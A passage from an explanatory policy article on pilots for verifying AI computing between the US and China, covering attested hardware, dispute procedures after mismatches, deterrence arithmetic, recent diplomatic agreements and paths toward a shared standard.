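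A small add-on computer in each server starts before the main machine, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the software and model, and a programmable network card restricts and measures traffic. Another device compares this evidence with a signed description of the declared job and issues a receipt. Lucid does not keep full copies of the traffic, so this version relies on signed measurements instead of re-executing recorded work. The company plans to add re-execution later.

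Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the plan in advance. The testers will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the hardware. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power to within 10 per cent, detecting when the chips are moved without authorisation, and repairing every serious vulnerability found. The partners agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

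The project is due to last 18 months. Lucid says the project will not produce a "treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The participants also do not include a rival state. A Chinese or American verifier would have to decide whether to trust Lucid's devices as well as Nvidia's.

Amodo Design, the company behind the memory-wipe tests, is working on re-execution. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, combining network taps with DiFR, the statistical comparison discussed earlier. Amodo's test would complement Lucid's because re-execution doesn't depend on the chip's own signature.

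Switzerland could host a more open effort. The Swiss used their Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, to develop Apertus, a model whose weights and training data they released. One proposal would have public computing centres, beginning with Alps, publish readings of power, temperature and clock speed from known workloads. Researchers could then test detectors at a larger scale than any of the 2026 power studies reached. The readings would come from the chips' own counters, which an operator can falsify, and the volunteers would mostly be organisations that nobody suspects, so the proposal is better suited to producing reference data than to checking compliance.

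More than 100 researchers discussed these methods on 17 May at a workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), hosted by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, reports that much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running. This is a good first claim for a pilot because current methods seem able to prove it and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting tampering by insiders. The summary lists proof of how much computation went into training as a direction for future research.

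Among the results published since August, the single-chip tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson are the most relevant to a pilot. Lucid and Amodo have described designs and targets for their complete systems, but Lucid's account includes no attack results yet and Amodo's includes no measurements.

### After a mismatch

The parties could also use a pilot to practise handling disputes while little is at stake. Suppose a re-executed record gives a different answer from the declared one. They could proceed as follows:

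1. The checkers seal the evidence and notify the prover within a day.
2. Both sides repeat the test, first on the same machine and then on one that a third party supplies.
3. Engineers look for a match on an agreed list of known faults, such as a wrong software version or a failed memory channel. The prover has to produce the repair log or other trace that the fault would have left.
4. If no known fault fits, the prover discloses more in agreed steps: the neighbouring records, then everything from that hour, then access to the server and the people who ran it.
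5. A joint panel with an outside chair decides by a fixed date whether the cause was an error or a violation.

If the models are secret, the extra disclosure would have to happen inside a guarded evaluation facility. A pilot would be a cheap way to find out which steps of increasing disclosure rivals would accept, a question Cankaya left open.

Plausible excuses weaken deterrence because a cheat fears a finding of guilt, not an alarm. If the verifier detects a violation with probability d, and the prover can explain away a share e of detections, the effective probability of exposure is

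q = d × (1 − e)

In the earlier example, where a state would lose four times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, q had to exceed 25 per cent. A detection rate of 40 per cent would be enough on its own. But if the prover could pass off half of the detected violations as accidents, q would fall to 20 per cent and the state could expect to gain by cheating.

One remedy is to limit how many mismatches a prover can explain away. The pilot would show how often equipment fails at an honest site. If failures cause an average of two mismatches a month, and these occur independently, six or more would occur in less than 2 per cent of months. The sixth mismatch in a month could then automatically trigger fuller disclosure, however reasonable the explanations. An honest site would still occasionally reach this limit, so reaching it should lead to an investigation, not an automatic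 finding of a violation.

False accusations can also damage a pilot, because they give the accused government good reason to stop cooperating. Suppose a site breaks the rules in one quarter out of 100, and the verifier catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest quarters. Only about 15 per cent of alarms would then point to real violations, so a government that accused its rival after every alarm would usually be wrong.

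Repeating the test can make alarms much more reliable. If a second test confirms 95 per cent of real violations and clears 95 per cent of false alarms, about 78 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. This holds only if the two tests fail for different reasons. Running the same faulty software again would repeat the mistake, so the procedure includes a third party's machine.

The parties also need to decide what happens after a violation is found. Wasil and colleagues list proportionate responses to non-compliance as a question for future research. In a pilot, the consequence might be no more than a published finding and a repeat of the test. In a treaty, the parties would need responses short of withdrawal, such as more frequent inspections or a temporary shutdown of the site. Otherwise they might ignore small violations because the only penalty was too severe.

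### What governments have agreed

Interest in verification grew after 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that more than 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity, through international coordination, to "pace" automated AI research, or control how quickly AI systems develop better AI systems. The institute recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

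In November 2024 the United States and China reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested extending it into a dialogue on military AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes new talks on AI safety as a key result of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, but warns that concerns about intent, access and verification could easily disrupt them.

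China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

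US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the official plan closest to a verification pilot, but two countries can compare test methods without inspecting each other's computers.

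Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

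None of these announcements commits the governments to joint verification work or mentions shared equipment, test sites, inspections or a research budget. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Unofficial cooperation is further along. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It groups the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will require more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

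American experts disagree about how ambitious the official talks should be. At a Brookings Institution event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding restraints. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis preferred standards and guidelines. He rejected arms control as a framework for now, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data.

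A pilot could suit all three because it would produce data without limiting anyone's AI development. It could also start outside government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends unofficial "Track II" meetings for less sensitive exchanges, and two universities could run the illustrated example as one of these exchanges. They would still need their governments' permission. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including access through computing power rented in overseas data centres. A Chinese team might therefore need an American licence to operate an H100 server even in a third country.

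### From a pilot to a standard

A successful pilot modeled on the example would leave training, secret models and chips from several makers untested. At the highest false-alarm rate that would still pass, a cluster of 10,000 chips could produce about 70 false alarms a day. A sensible next stage would be a declared training run on a few hundred chips, which would generate the internal traffic that a pair of inference servers does not. Lucid expects the hardest parts of scaling up to be handling the number of devices and making sure that technicians have installed them correctly.

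Someone would then have to write a standard. The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission has American and Chinese members, and could define formats for job descriptions, receipts and test reports. Its standards are voluntary and usually take about three years to write. The two governments would be better placed to set limits, inspection rights and pass marks, because those are political decisions. American and Soviet negotiators wrote the 1990 protocol themselves, using what their scientists had learned.

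Certifying the equipment is harder than certifying ordinary meters, because an accurate meter can still contain a hidden transmitter. The American and Chinese national measurement institutes already recognise each other's calibration certificates under a 1999 arrangement, which could cover a power meter's accuracy but not its security. About thirty countries, including the United States but not China, recognise each other's security certificates for computer products through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers only modest levels of assurance. Even friendly states prefer to test their most sensitive equipment themselves.

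Rivals should therefore accept each other's test methods without having to accept each other's results. Each side's laboratory would pick random samples from every production batch, run the agreed tests and publish its findings. A batch would enter service only if both laboratories passed it. If they disagreed, they would exchange the samples and repeat the tests together, with a third laboratory observing.

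A design that passed testing would need retesting after every software update, and attackers would keep finding new flaws in it. The standard would have to specify how quickly each side must disclose a flaw, who may approve an urgent repair, and what evidence counts in the meantime. Without those rules, a government could stop inspections indefinitely by finding fault with the equipment.
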